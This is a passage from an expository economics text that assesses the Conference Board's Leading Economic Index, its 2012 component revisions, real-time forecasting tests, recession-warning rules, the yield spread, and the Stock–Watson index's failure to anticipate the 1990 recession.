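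The researchers had better arguments for the credit index than its good fit to 2008. They drew on economic theory, some of it from the 1980s, about how weak balance sheets limit what firms can borrow and what banks can lend. These limits matter most in a financial crisis, and neither stock prices nor the yield spread measures them directly. Replacing real M2 with the credit index also reduced the average squared error by 7% to 23% in simulated real-time forecasts of the CEI for 1996 to 2011. The researchers did not use these forecasts to choose the six series, but they chose them knowing what had happened in 2008, and an average of squared errors gives extra weight to large misses, which are most likely in a crisis.

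Two decades of poor performance made a strong case for dropping real M2. But support for these six replacements came mostly from theory and two recessions, and the crisis provided most of the gain.

The credit index soon had to be changed too, because bank traders had manipulated LIBOR and regulators arranged to phase it out. In 2022 the Conference Board switched the affected series to rates on repurchase agreements and to SOFR, a rate on overnight loans secured by Treasury securities. The switch was unavoidable, but it may have changed what the index measures. The LIBOR spread widened in 2007 and 2008 largely because banks were afraid to lend to each other without collateral. A rate on secured loans reflects much less of that fear, so the new series may not move the same way in another banking crisis.

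### The other replacements of 2012

The table below compares the old and new versions on both tests. Lower scores are better on the recession test, shown here for one to two quarters ahead, and higher scores are better on the timing test. The figures for consumer expectations cover only the years since 1978.

| Change | Recession test, old → new | Timing test, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier deliveries → ISM new orders | 0.277 → 0.198 | −12 → 1 |
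| Capital goods orders → the same without aircraft | 0.237 → 0.234 | −8 → 1 |
| Michigan consumer expectations → average of two surveys | 0.255 → 0.186 | 5 → 5 |
| Whole LEI, with all changes | 0.151 → 0.142 | 21 → 19 |

Supplier deliveries had the weakest record. They had lagged recoveries by more than five months on average, and over the previous two decades they had not consistently turned before the economy did. New orders from the same survey led peaks by three months on average, and at troughs they turned at about the same time as the economy.

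The researchers also considered new orders minus inventories. That series scored 8 on the timing test, compared with 1 for new orders alone, and it also did better on the recession test at two to three quarters ahead. They would probably have chosen it on historical fit alone, but they rejected it because its theoretical basis was more doubtful and the difference between two survey indexes is hard to interpret.

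The new measure of consumer expectations looks more like it was chosen for its results. Levanon and colleagues ranked 23 measures from the University of Michigan and Conference Board surveys. They chose the average of two questions, one from each survey, about the economy in twelve months and business conditions in six. This average ranked second, but the period included only five recessions, and with 23 candidates some will score well by luck. Averaging the two surveys reduces this risk somewhat, because the Michigan measures had done better before 1996 and the Conference Board's had improved since.

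Much of the apparent gain also came from using the level of expectations instead of the monthly change. The Michigan expectations index alone scored 0.213 as a level and 0.244 as a change. That choice has visibly affected the LEI recently. The Conference Board reported that the LEI fell by 1.2% between May and November 2025, and that weak consumer expectations had led its decline throughout the year. Yet most components were rising, with the six-month diffusion index at 80, and real GDP had grown at a 4.4% rate in the third quarter. Consumers may yet prove right about where the economy is heading, but persistently low expectations can now pull down the index while most other evidence improves.

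Aircraft orders were removed for a different reason. Manufacturers can take up to five years to start building an aircraft after receiving the order, and the orders come in large, irregular batches, so they are a poor guide to production in the coming months. That could justify leaving them out even without evidence from past recessions. Their removal made the series smoother, did not shift any turning points in the LEI, and made almost no difference to forecasts.

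In tests of the index as a whole, the new version scored slightly worse on timing than the old one, but it gave no signals far from a recession, while the old one gave three. Haver Analytics' *New Leading Credit Index Gives Mixed Signals for Total Economy* (2012) remarked that the selection relied on numerical procedures and lacked an overall view of how the economy works. This criticism is too harsh on the credit index and the choice of new orders, but it fits the consumer surveys fairly well.

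### Revising by judgment or by rule

The Conference Board already updates the weights by rule in its yearly revision. In January 2026 it announced that it would move this revision from January to June so that the sample could include the whole of the previous calendar year. The factors for June 2026 would use data up to December 2025, instead of stopping at December 2024 as they would have with a January revision.

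The index's publisher chooses the components by judgment, at irregular intervals. Abberger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Using rule-based updating procedures to improve the performance of composite indicators* for making such updates by rule as well. Under such a rule, an agency decides in advance which series are candidates, which test they must pass and how often it will repeat the selection, and then accepts the result.

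A rule might have removed real M2 much earlier if it did not rely on recessions alone. A test of whether each component leads monthly growth in the CEI would have had more than a hundred new observations in the 1990s, including the years when real M2 began to lag. Rules also make hindsight easier to detect, because a researcher can run a rule on the data available in 1995 or 2005 and see which components it would have picked. Researchers cannot test an advisory panel this way, because its members already know what happened afterwards.

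But a rule can react badly to an unusual event, as the yearly update of the weights probably did to the jump in unemployment claims in 2020. A panel could have decided to leave out those months. Frequent automatic changes would also make the index harder to explain, and some would only reflect noise. A rule still requires some judgment, since someone has to choose the candidates and the test, and that person also knows the past. If bank funding spreads had not been among the candidates in 2005, no rule could have selected them.

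Keeping the same components is also risky, as real M2's failure in 2007 showed. But the greater danger is treating the revised history as a track record. The LEI's published history now uses real M2 for the decades when it mostly led the economy and the credit index for the period when real M2 failed. No one who followed the index before 2012 had that combination. The only clean test of a revision is how the index performs afterward, and the United States has had just one recession since January 2012. It began in February 2020 with a pandemic, which no measure of credit or factory orders could have been expected to signal in advance.

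## How well the index forecast with the data available at the time

Researchers who reconstructed the LEI as it stood each month, before later revisions, found that much of its apparent forecasting power disappeared. The size of the loss depends on the forecast target and the test design.

### What a revision changes

The benchmark revision of June 2026 raised the LEI for April from 97.4 to about 99.2. A reader who compared the original April figure with the 99.1 later reported for June would have seen a rise of 1.7% in two months, but the revised series fell by about 0.1% over those months.

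Forecasters can avoid that mistake by taking both figures from the same release. This does not help when a later revision changes the growth rates, because the revised figures do not exist when the forecast is due.

A vintage is the whole series as published in a given month. The LEI's December 1968 vintage covered January 1959 to October 1968. The next vintage added November and could revise any earlier figure. In a real-time test, a researcher fits a forecasting equation to one vintage, makes a forecast, and repeats this with every later vintage. The researcher then compares the forecasts with what happened.

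### The Diebold–Rudebusch test

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, were among the first to test the index using only the data forecasters had at the time. Some earlier researchers had fitted an equation to the whole sample and measured how closely it fit. Others had run a harder test, fitting the equation to part of the sample and forecasting the rest, but they still used an index that later revisions had improved. For each month, Diebold and Rudebusch used the provisional and partly revised figures then available and refitted the equation.

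They forecast industrial production from 1968 to 1988 and tested whether adding the LEI to a benchmark autoregression made the errors smaller. It made them substantially smaller with revised data, but the benefit disappeared with the data available at the time, and in many cases the autoregression alone forecast best.

Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes in the list of components, which can flatter the index's past record, were responsible.

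### The Conference Board's replies

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, repeated the exercise at the Conference Board with 407 vintages from 1968 to 2002. They replaced industrial production with the CEI, which the LEI is designed to lead, and forecast growth over spans of one to nine months. In outline, their equation was:

growth of the CEI = constant + past growth of the CEI + past growth of the LEI + error

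They ran 36 versions with different horizons, spans and numbers of past values. The table shows the average squared error of these versions, multiplied by 100,000. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the improvement from adding the LEI remains when the forecasts use the index available at the time instead of the revised one.

| Forecast period | CEI's own past only | With the revised LEI | With the LEI as published | Improvement that remains |
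|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1988 | 10.94 | 6.88 | 10.11 | 20% |
| 1989–2002 | 3.72 | 2.97 | 3.34 | 50% |
| 1968–2002 | 8.03 | 5.31 | 7.39 | 24% |

In the years that Diebold and Rudebusch had studied, the revised LEI reduced the forecast error by 37% and the published LEI by about 8%. About four-fifths of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared, even in a test by the index's own publisher. McGuckin and Ozyildirim emphasized that the published index still reduced the error in 29 of the 36 versions. They attributed the difference from the earlier result mainly to the forecasting equation, since Diebold and Rudebusch had used monthly levels and changes.

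They also tested the suspicion that the Conference Board had chosen the 1996 list of components to fit the past. Using real-time data for each series, they calculated the LEI for 1989 to 2002 with the 1989 list and again with the 1996 list. If the suspicion was right, the 1996 list should have done better on revised data before 1996. It did worse, reducing the error by 21%, compared with 27% for the 1989 list. On real-time data for the whole period, however, the 1996 list reduced the error by 12%, while the 1989 list increased it by 2%.

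This is good evidence that the 1996 revision did more than fit past data, although only one recession, in 2001, came after it. It does not settle whether the same is true of earlier revisions. McGuckin and Ozyildirim had real-time data for the separate components only from 1989, so they could not run the same check on the years when the published index lost most of its advantage.

Another reply was that the index had been needlessly out of date. Before 2001, the Conference Board waited for figures for every component, so in the first week of March it published the index for January. Under the new procedure, it published the February index in the third week of March, using estimates for the three components that were late. In *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators*, McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz (2003) tested how the delay affected forecasts. Forecasts from an index one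 month older had larger errors in 67 of 72 comparisons. They concluded that the gain in timeliness outweighed the errors in the estimates.

The test used the 1996 list of ten components throughout, including for years before the list existed. Even an index compiled under the old, slower procedure reduced the forecast error in 30 of 36 versions. This result shows what the ten components could have contributed, but forecasters in the early 1990s were using a different index.

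### A test that reversed both results

Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, objected that the Conference Board's tests were not fully real-time. In one version, the equation predicted the CEI's growth over nine months from data that ran through the eighth month. The benchmark had the same advantage, so this did not necessarily favor the LEI, but a forecast of a period that is mostly over is of little use for making decisions. The equations also used past values of the CEI in their final, revised form.

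Heij and colleagues used the vintages from January 1989 to May 2009. For each vintage, they fitted the equations to the latest ten years of data and forecast growth over the next one, three and six months. They made the forecasts using only the figures available at the time and judged them against the final figures.

For industrial production, adding the LEI reduced the average squared error by 8%, 14% and 15% at one, three and six months, all statistically significant gains. For the CEI, adding it made no difference at one month and increased the error by 6% and 4% at three and six months. Both results differ from earlier findings, in which Diebold and Rudebusch saw no benefit for industrial production and the Conference Board saw a benefit for the CEI.

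The quality of the first figures is part of the explanation. The correlation between the first and final estimates of monthly growth was 0.85 for industrial production but only 0.55 for the CEI. An equation fitted to the CEI's early figures therefore partly reflects errors in those figures.

The Diebold–Rudebusch test may also have understated how well the index forecast. According to Heij and colleagues, it combined real-time figures for the LEI with final figures for past industrial production, so the benchmark used information that nobody had at the time. When Heij and colleagues used the same mixture, the LEI's gains were significant only one month ahead. The journal version of their work, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), calls the mixture unrealistic and says it obscures the index's predictive ability. The mixture probably doesn't fully explain why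 the two studies' results differ, because they also cover different periods, and revisions to industrial production appear to have become less erratic after 1988.

Adding the LEI to the six-month forecasts of the CEI had about zero effect on average, mostly because of poor results in one period. In 1989–1993, which included a recession, it made the forecasts 28% worse. In each of the next three five-year periods, including the one that covered 2008, it made them between 7% and 15% better.

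However, better growth forecasts did not produce clear warnings. Heij and colleagues converted their forecasts into probabilities that the CEI would fall in both of the next two quarters. Every method missed the 2001 recession and the early stage of the one that began in December 2007. Well into that second recession, the probability from the equation with the LEI was still only about 25%.

### Simple warning rules

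Many users of the index count its declines instead of fitting an equation. *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?*, Filardo's 1999 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared four such rules on the six recessions that began between 1960 and 1990. Two rules required two or three consecutive monthly declines. The other two also required each decline to be at least half a standard deviation below the index's average growth.

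If a warning came after the recession began, the table counts it as a miss. The last column is the share of warnings, timely or false, that a recession followed.

| Rule | Recessions signaled in time | Missed | False signals | Lead of timely warnings | Share followed by a recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines | 6 | 0 | 9 | 7–14 months | 40% |
| Two large declines | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7–14 months | 56% |
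| Three declines | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6–13 months | 56% |
| Three large declines | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2–9 months | 71% |

No rule is best for every purpose. Moving from three declines to two catches one more recession but gives five more false signals. On this record, and ignoring the extra month of lead, the two-month rule is better only if missing a recession does more than five times as much harm as a false signal. Requiring three large declines gives the fewest false signals, but it shortens the warning before the 1980 recession from 13 months to two. After the publication delay, that left only about one month to act.

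All the rules except the simple two-month one missed the recession that began in August 1990, as did a model-based index that James Stock and Mark Watson had built in the 1980s. The two-month rule is counted as having warned of the recession 14 months ahead, which is generous, because a reader who prepared at once would have waited more than a year for it to begin.

Filardo also credits the three-month rule with a successful warning 13 months before the recession began in February 1980. Judging by the dates, this warning seems to have come from the same 1978 decline in the index that the Conference Board's 2001 handbook counts as a false alarm because of its twelve-month cut-off.

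Even under one rule, the number of false signals depends partly on how they are defined. Filardo's list for the three-declines rule includes 1966, 1987, 1988, 1993 and 1995, but his total is four, most likely because he treated 1987 and 1988 as one episode. The handbook's list includes 1978 but not 1988 or 1993.

Some signals counted as false may have been useful. Filardo points out that policymakers who see a warning can cut interest rates and prevent the recession, which makes the warning look false. This is hard to verify in any particular case. By Filardo's account, the NBER came close to calling the 1966 pause in growth a recession, so the case for giving the index partial credit is stronger there than for a signal in the middle of steady growth.

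Six recessions are also too few to show that the two-month rule, which caught all six, catches recessions more reliably than the other rules. If a rule has the same chance of catching each recession, catching five out of six is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to more than 99%.

### The rules in real time

The results in the table come from revised data. Filardo also applied the three-month rule to 256 vintages of the index, from January 1977 to April 1998. For both the recession that began in August 1981 and the 1990 recession, the warning came anywhere from twelve months before the start to three months after it, depending on the vintage.

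For the recession that began in December 1973, the index's signal came between eight months before the start and four months after it, depending on the vintage. All these vintages appeared after the recession had ended, so the one-year difference between them does not show whether anyone received a warning.

Revisions also tended to remove false signals, which made the rules look more accurate than they had been in use. Filardo concluded that analysts should be wary of the rules. McGuckin and colleagues cite his 2002 study, in which some simple rules and probability models did well in real time around the 2001 recession. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one recession.

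More elaborate use of the same index did not solve the problem. Salih Neftçi had proposed a model in 1982 that updates a probability of recession each month, so that a single good month does not cancel the earlier evidence. In Filardo's version, the probability is:

Pₜ = AₜFʳ / [AₜFʳ + (1 − Aₜ)Fᵉ], where Aₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + 0.02(1 − Pₜ₋₁)

Aₜ is the probability before the latest reading of the index. It equals last month's probability plus a 2% chance that the economy has since turned. Fʳ and Fᵉ measure how likely the latest reading is when a recession is approaching and when it is not. The model gives a warning when Pₜ passes 95%.

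If the probability starts at zero and each reading is five times as likely before a recession as in an ordinary expansion, the probability rises to 9%, 38%, 77%, 94% and 99%, so the warning comes in the fifth month. If the fourth reading were equally likely in both cases, the probability would stay at about 77%, whereas a rule that counts consecutive declines would restart from zero.

Before the 1990 recession, the revised LEI fell in four of five months in early 1989, which was enough to trigger a warning from Neftçi's model but not from the three-month rule. The model's warning came 14 months before the recession with the revised data, but a month after it had begun with some other vintages. The model makes better use of the index's history than the rule does, but errors in that history also affect its warnings.

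### The index against the yield spread

Interest rates and share prices avoid most of this trouble because nobody revises them. Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin argued in 1998 that financial indicators, especially interest-rate spreads, predict recessions better than the composite. Filardo reports that they found spreads reliable at fairly long horizons.

Filardo tested this with a probit model, which converts a weighted sum of indicators into a probability of recession. He combined the growth of the LEI with share prices, a corporate bond spread and the change in the spread between ten-year and three-month Treasury yields. The LEI's contribution depended on the horizon. One to three months ahead, the model missed only the 1960 recession but gave three false signals. Ten to twelve months ahead, the Treasury spread was the only indicator with significant predictive power. At that horizon,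 the model gave no false signals but missed three of the six recessions, those of 1960, 1970 and 1990.

The spread became the stronger predictor at long horizons, though it was far from a complete warning system. Its advantage was clearer in real-time data. Revisions to the LEI made little difference to the probit model's results because most of the model's information came from markets.

Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked its participants every quarter for the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. In *Forecasting Recessions*, Rudebusch and Williams (2007) compared the average answers with the probabilities from a probit model that used only the Treasury spread and was refitted with the data available at each date. They counted any quarter of falling GDP as a recession quarter, a definition that captured 14 of the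 NBER's 21 recession quarters and added five that the NBER did not count.

The forecasters did slightly better than the model for the current quarter, though the difference was not statistically significant. The model was significantly more accurate three and four quarters ahead. In most cases this was still true in the last 20 years of the sample, after economists had widely publicized the spread's record. Rudebusch and Williams called it a puzzle that professionals had not learned to use a free figure that was available daily.

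This result has held up. *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions* (Croushore and Marsten, 2014) extended the sample to include the 2007–2009 recession, varied its start and end dates, and reached the same conclusion. *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, also lists a 2024 study by Coe and Vahey that found the spread and broader financial conditions both did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons.

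Rudebusch and Williams compared the spread's forecasts with those of forecasters, not with the LEI's. Forecasters could read the LEI every month, so the results suggest that whatever they learned from it did not make up for neglecting the spread. This is only indirect evidence about the LEI, because forecasters may have used it badly too.

The Conference Board's 2011 tests, described earlier, compared the index with the spread, and the index did better. But the tests used revised data and scored the models on the same recessions researchers had fitted them to. Both choices help an index whose data and components change more than they help the spread, which is not revised.

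The evidence therefore favors the spread for a warning about a year ahead. The composite probably adds information at one or two quarters, since orders, hours and unemployment claims start to reflect a downturn as it approaches. The spread is part of the LEI, so a user who treats a negative spread and a falling LEI as two separate warnings may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

The composite's weights may also leave some of its information unused. In the tests by Heij and colleagues, principal component analysis of the same ten indicators reduced the errors for industrial production by 14%, 17% and 20%, compared with 8%, 14% and 15% for the LEI, though the differences between the two methods were not significant. A plain regression on the ten separate indicators did far better in the last twelve forecasts, most of which fell in the 2008 recession, reducing the error for the CEI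 by 48% to 69%, depending on the horizon. But nobody could have known beforehand that the regression would help so much in that recession. It did worst of all the methods on the CEI in 1989–1993 at one and three months, and it gave the most false recession signals during expansions.

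## The Stock–Watson experimental index and the missed recession of 1990

The regression that did so well in 2008 fitted its weights to past growth, whereas the LEI bases its weights only on volatility. In the late 1980s, the economists James Stock and Mark Watson built a leading index for the NBER using fitted weights. They wanted a formal statistical model to replace much of the judgment behind the official index, which the Commerce Department then published (Stock and Watson, 1989, *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*). The new index missed the first recession after its release, and they investigated why in unusual detail.

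### One unobserved state of the economy

Stock and Watson began with a question that the older indices had left vague: what do leading indicators lead? National output alone was not a good answer. A drought can cut farm output, and total output with it, while employment and every other industry hold steady, and few economists would call that a recession. They therefore defined the "state of the economy", C, as whatever makes several broad measures of activity move together. Nobody observes C directly. The model infers it from the same four series as the CEI (production, income, sales and employment), except that it measures employment in hours worked. For each series i, in simplified form:

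growth of series i = its average growth + gᵢ × ΔC + uᵢ

Here ΔC is the growth of C, gᵢ is how strongly series i responds to it, and uᵢ is the part of the movement specific to that series. The model assumes that the four u terms are unrelated to each other and to C. If a strike cuts industrial production while income, sales and hours hold up, most of the drop is assigned to the u term for industrial production. If all four series fall together, the estimate of C falls.

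After putting the series on a common scale, Stock and Watson estimated that the response to C was 0.71 for production, 0.50 for income and 0.45 for sales. Hours responded by 0.53 in the same month and also reacted to earlier changes in C, so they lagged slightly. The resulting coincident index closely matched the official one, with a correlation of 0.95 between their growth rates. This part of the work clarified the meaning of the existing index more than it changed the numbers.

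The larger change was in the leading index. A further equation forecasts C from its own past and from seven leading indicators:

ΔC next month = constant + (weights × recent ΔC) + (weights × recent leading indicators) + error

Other equations forecast the seven indicators themselves, so the model can forecast several months ahead. The experimental leading index is the model's forecast of C's growth over the next six months, at an annual rate. Anyone can later compare this forecast with what happened, which isn't possible with the level of the official index.

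### From a growth forecast to a recession probability

The NBER's committee follows no formula, but Stock and Watson needed one that a computer could apply. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (1993) counts a month as part of a recession if it falls within six consecutive months when the growth of C is below a threshold, or within a nine-month span when growth is below that threshold in at least seven months, including the first and last. It defines expansions the same way, but with growth above a higher threshold. Both thresholds vary at random, partly to imitate differences of opinion among the committee's members.

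To find the probability of recession in a given month, the computer simulates thousands of possible paths for C, from eight months before that month to eight months after. It discards paths that match neither pattern and calculates:

probability of recession = recession paths / (recession paths + expansion paths)

If 60 of 2,000 simulated paths show a recession, the probability of recession is 3%. The paths vary randomly by the usual size of the model's errors, but they center on the growth forecast, so a forecast that is far too high makes the probability of recession far too low.

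### Seven indicators from 280

Stock and Watson started with about 280 series and cut them to a short list of 55, mainly by testing how well each one anticipated the official coincident index. More than 200 million different sets of seven can be drawn from 55 series. Instead of trying them all, they added one series at a time, keeping the one that most improved the forecast, and repeated this from different starting points. They settled on the series that came up most often:

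- building permits for new homes
- manufacturers' unfilled orders for durable goods
- part-time work by people whose employers had too little work for them
- the exchange rate of the dollar
- the change in the ten-year Treasury yield
- the gap between ten-year and one-year Treasury yields
- the paper–bill spread, which is the extra interest that companies pay over the Treasury on six-month debt

Both interest-rate gaps made economic sense as leading indicators. Short-term rates rise above long-term ones when the Federal Reserve tightens policy or investors expect a downturn, and lenders charge companies higher rates when they fear defaults.

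Choosing so few series from so many risks overfitting, or fitting a model to accidents of the past that will not recur. Stock and Watson measured this risk by applying their selection procedure to 50 series of random noise. Without any leading indicators, the economy's past growth explained 16% of the variation in growth over the next six months. Adding seven noise series raised the figure to 23% in one trial and 27% in another. In a more realistic simulation, where most of the candidates carried some real information, the selected models seemed to explain 75% of the variation on average but actually explained 62%.

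The actual index explained 63% of the variation in the data used to build it. Deducting 13 points would leave 50%, still above the official index's maximum of 42%. But the simulations kept the relationships between the series fixed, so they could show how much chance might inflate the index's fit, but not what would happen if the economy began to behave differently.

### The record before publication

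The recession probabilities also looked good on the data that Stock and Watson used to fit the model. The table covers forecasts six months ahead for 1962 to 1988.

| Forecast probability of recession | Months | Months in recession | Share in recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 251 | 4 | 2% |
| 25% to 50% | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 50% to 75% | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| 75% or more | 32 | 25 | 78% |

Low recession probabilities were almost always right, and only 7 of the 32 high ones were wrong. The forecasts were slightly too high, averaging 90% in the top group.

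However, the 49 recession months in the table came from four recessions. Months within one recession have the same causes, so the table does not provide 49 separate tests. Stock and Watson acknowledged that there were too few turning points to calculate a reliable error rate for forecasting the start of a recession, which is what most users of such an index want to know.

### The autumn of 1990

The model used data up to September 1988, and the monthly releases began in May 1989. At first the model forecast well. Interest rates rose sharply in the winter of 1988–89, and the probability of recession six months ahead reached 32% in March before falling as rates eased. The economy slowed and then recovered, much as forecast. In June 1990, the forecast for the next three months was off by only 0.4 percentage points at an annual rate.

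The recession began in July 1990, but the August index forecast that C would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the following six months, and the estimated probability of a recession in February 1991 was about 3%. C instead shrank at an annual rate of 7.3%. Because C swings more widely than national output, the error was equivalent to a little over six percentage points of output growth.

In October 1990, the economist George Perry pointed out in *Experimental Index Will Test Traditional Theories* that, in contrast to the experimental index, the official index had fallen sharply in August and most forecasters saw the economy slowing. He also suggested why the experimental index might be wrong. The gap between long and short interest rates is a strong warning sign when the Federal Reserve causes a recession by raising short-term rates, but it might not signal a recession with another cause.

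The model was better at detecting the recession once activity fell steeply. Its estimated probability that the economy was already in recession rose from 28% on October's data to 80% on November's. The NBER did not announce the July peak until the following April, so the estimate was useful for describing current conditions. However, the estimated probability of being in recession six months ahead stayed below 20% throughout, so the model gave no advance warning.

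### Finding the fault

Stock and Watson first ruled out several explanations. Later revisions to the data typically changed the growth forecast by less than 0.4 points. The definition of a recession made little difference either. Even if output growth below about 1.3% had counted as a recession, September's probability would have risen only from 3% to 13%.

They also considered whether the model had too many weights to estimate reliably from the data. To test this, they made a separate forecast from each of the seven indicators and combined the seven forecasts, once with equal weights and once with fitted weights. The table shows typical errors (root mean squared errors) for forecasts of six-month growth, in percentage points at an annual rate.

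| Forecast | Jan 1962–Sept 1988 | Oct 1988–Apr 1990 | May–Aug 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same growth rate every month | 4.38 | 1.75 | 7.61 |
| Experimental leading index | 2.76 | 1.39 | 7.62 |
| Same seven indicators, equal weights | 3.57 | 1.31 | 7.54 |
| Same seven indicators, fitted weights | 2.78 | 1.54 | 8.36 |
| Alternative index without interest rates | 3.80 | 1.57 | 5.24 |

The simpler versions failed just as badly, so the model's structure explains little of the failure. The table also shows that the good forecasts before May 1990 proved little, because growth was so steady that forecasting the same rate every month would have worked nearly as well. When growth collapsed, the index did no better than that constant forecast.

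The alternative index kept building permits, unfilled orders and the exchange rate, but replaced the other four indicators with series such as factory hours and help-wanted advertising. It performed much worse than the main index on the older data but much better in 1990, which suggested that the main index missed the recession because of its choice of indicators.

The interest-rate series had behaved differently before earlier recessions. One-year Treasury yields were 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points above ten-year yields in the month before the peaks of 1973, 1980 and 1981, but 0.4 points below them in July 1990. The paper–bill spread was between 1.0 and 1.6 points before those earlier peaks, but 0.4 points in June 1990, close to its long-run average.

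Stock and Watson explained that recessions since at least 1969 had followed tight monetary policy, while policy in 1990 was much less restrictive. The 1990 downturn came instead with a sharp loss of consumer and business confidence and fear of war in the Persian Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait. But financial series were only part of the problem, since the index would still have forecast growth of 1.7% in September without the contributions of the Treasury yield gap and the exchange rate.

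### Why better indicators were hard to find in advance

Stock and Watson then examined 45 indicators, including their own seven, and found that almost all had failed. When each was used alone to forecast growth from May to August 1990, only five had an average error below six points: building permits, help-wanted advertising, the real money supply (M2), consumer expectations, and a measure of how companies divided their borrowing between banks and the short-term debt market.

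An indicator's past performance did not reliably predict how well it would forecast the 1990 recession. The paper–bill spread had the smallest typical error of any single indicator between 1962 and 1988, followed by an indicator of whether the Treasury yield curve was inverted. In mid-1990 these two had the largest errors. But real M2, which had the third-best record, had the smallest error in 1990, so distrusting the indicators that had worked before would have failed too. The 1990 rankings rest on four overlapping forecasts of one downturn, so small differences between them mean little.

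With hindsight, it was easy to build an index that would have predicted the recession. Stock and Watson listed fifteen candidate series, leaving out interest rates and exchange rates and including several series because they had done well in 1990. They tried all 16,383 combinations of up to seven series and ranked them by their fit to the data before October 1988. When they put the best combination into the original model, the probability of recession six months ahead was between 84% and 92% in each month from July to October 1990. But the same index would have given almost no warning of the 1969 and 1974 recessions, which the original index was built to match, and only ambiguous signals in 1979 and 1981.

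They repeated the search with interest rates and the exchange rate included again, alongside stock prices, new orders, consumer expectations and oil prices. All fifteen of the best-fitting combinations included the paper–bill spread, and all but one had a typical error above six points in mid-1990. The series that would have helped were available, but a search based on past fit still favored the paper–bill spread just before it became misleading.

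The main limit of fitted weights is that using them assumes the next event will resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter for the indicators. More months of data make the weights look more precise but do little to test that assumption if the recessions in the data had similar causes.

Spreading the weight over many indicators did not solve the problem in 1990. An equally weighted average of forecasts from 41 leading indicators had an error of 7.4 points, barely below the 7.6 from forecasting a constant growth rate. When Stock and Watson fitted the 41 weights to past data, the error fell to 2.2 points on that data but was still 7.0 on new data.

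Kenneth Wallis, an econometrician who commented on the 1993 paper, recalled that some critics had seen weaknesses in the index before the recession. In 1989, Christopher Sims had questioned its heavy reliance on interest rates, which account for three of the seven indicators. Victor Zarnowitz and Phillip Braun had objected to the inclusion of the exchange rate and the absence of supplier deliveries, a component of the official index. Sims's warning was sound, and the exchange rate did mislead in 1990. But supplier deliveries, used alone, also did worse than the experimental index, so it was easier to see that the index relied heavily on one kind of evidence than to know what to use instead.

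### Different indicators in 2001

The next recession, which began in March 2001, tested the lessons of 1990. Companies cut investment, especially in information technology, and share prices fell. Professional forecasters missed it. *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) reports that in late 2000 the median forecast was for output to grow at a rate of 3.3% in the first quarter of 2001, and that forecasters put the probability of a decline at only 11% on average, but output fell. By the fourth quarter, they put the probability of a decline in that quarter at 82%, but output grew at a rate of 2.7%.

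For this study, Stock and Watson made separate forecasts from 37 indicators. They refitted each equation using only data from earlier periods, though with revised figures. The table compares seven indicators in the two recessions. The 1990 column gives each indicator's average error in points, compared with 7.5 for a forecast of constant growth. The 2001 column gives the squared error in forecasting output growth over two quarters, as a ratio to the squared error of a forecast from past output alone, so a figure below 1 means the indicator helped. The yield spread is the ten-year Treasury yield minus the one-year yield in 1990 and minus the federal funds rate in 2001.

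| Indicator | Average error, May–Aug 1990 | Relative squared error, 1999–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Real M2 | 4.6 | 2.06 |
| Building permits | 4.7 | 1.30 |
| Consumer expectations | 5.7 | 1.96 |
| Stock prices | 7.2 | 0.83 |
| New claims for unemployment insurance | 7.7 | 0.75 |
| Yield spread | 7.8 | 0.86 |
| Paper–bill spread | 9.2 | 1.31 |

The three indicators in the table that did best in 1990 all made forecasts worse in 2001, because home building, consumer confidence and the money supply stayed strong. The yield spread, which had been misleading in 1990, was useful again in 2001. Someone who had responded to the 1990 failure by replacing interest rates with building permits and consumer surveys would have chosen indicators suited to 1990 but not to 2001. Only the paper–bill spread, the best single indicator before 1988, did badly in both recessions.

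Even the successes of 2001 were partial. Forecasts based on share prices and the yield spread showed growth slowing but staying positive, so they did not signal a recession. The gap between the yields on risky and safe corporate bonds correctly indicated a substantial slowdown, but it had also indicated one in 1998 that did not happen.

Stock and Watson concluded that "every decline in economic activity declines in its own way". They found averaging somewhat encouraging, since a simple mean of the forecasts from all the indicators reduced the squared error by 5% two quarters ahead and 6% four quarters ahead. Giving more weight to the indicators with the best recent records reduced it by only 3% and 2%. These differences are small and come from one episode, but they offer no support for weighting by past success. Unemployment claims alone reduced the two-quarter error by 25%, but a forecaster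 in 1999 had no clear way of knowing that claims would forecast well and building permits would not.

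## The OECD's leading indicators and the ECRI recession call of 2011

Stock and Watson could work out why their index failed in 1990 because they had published the model and specified exactly what it forecast. Two other well-known composites each lack one of these. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes its method, but its indices forecast an event that is hard to date. The Economic Cycle Research Institute (ECRI), a private forecaster, warns of recessions, but it keeps its methods largely private and uses judgment to decide when to announce one. In September 2011 it announced a US recession that did not occur.

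### Slowdowns and recessions

A recession is a fall in the level of activity, so it begins when growth drops below zero. The OECD instead follows the growth cycle, which is the movement of activity above and below its long-run trend. This cycle turns when growth crosses its trend rate.

Suppose that trend growth is 0.5% a quarter and that output grows by 0.9%, 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.1%, −0.3%, −0.2%, 0.2% and 0.7% over eight quarters. The growth cycle peaks at the end of the second quarter, because growth then drops below 0.5%, but output keeps rising until the end of the fourth. Output reaches its low at the end of the sixth quarter but keeps falling relative to trend until the end of the seventh. The growth-cycle downturn therefore lasts five quarters, while the fall in output lasts only two. If growth had never gone below 0.1%, there would still have been a growth-cycle downturn, but no recession.

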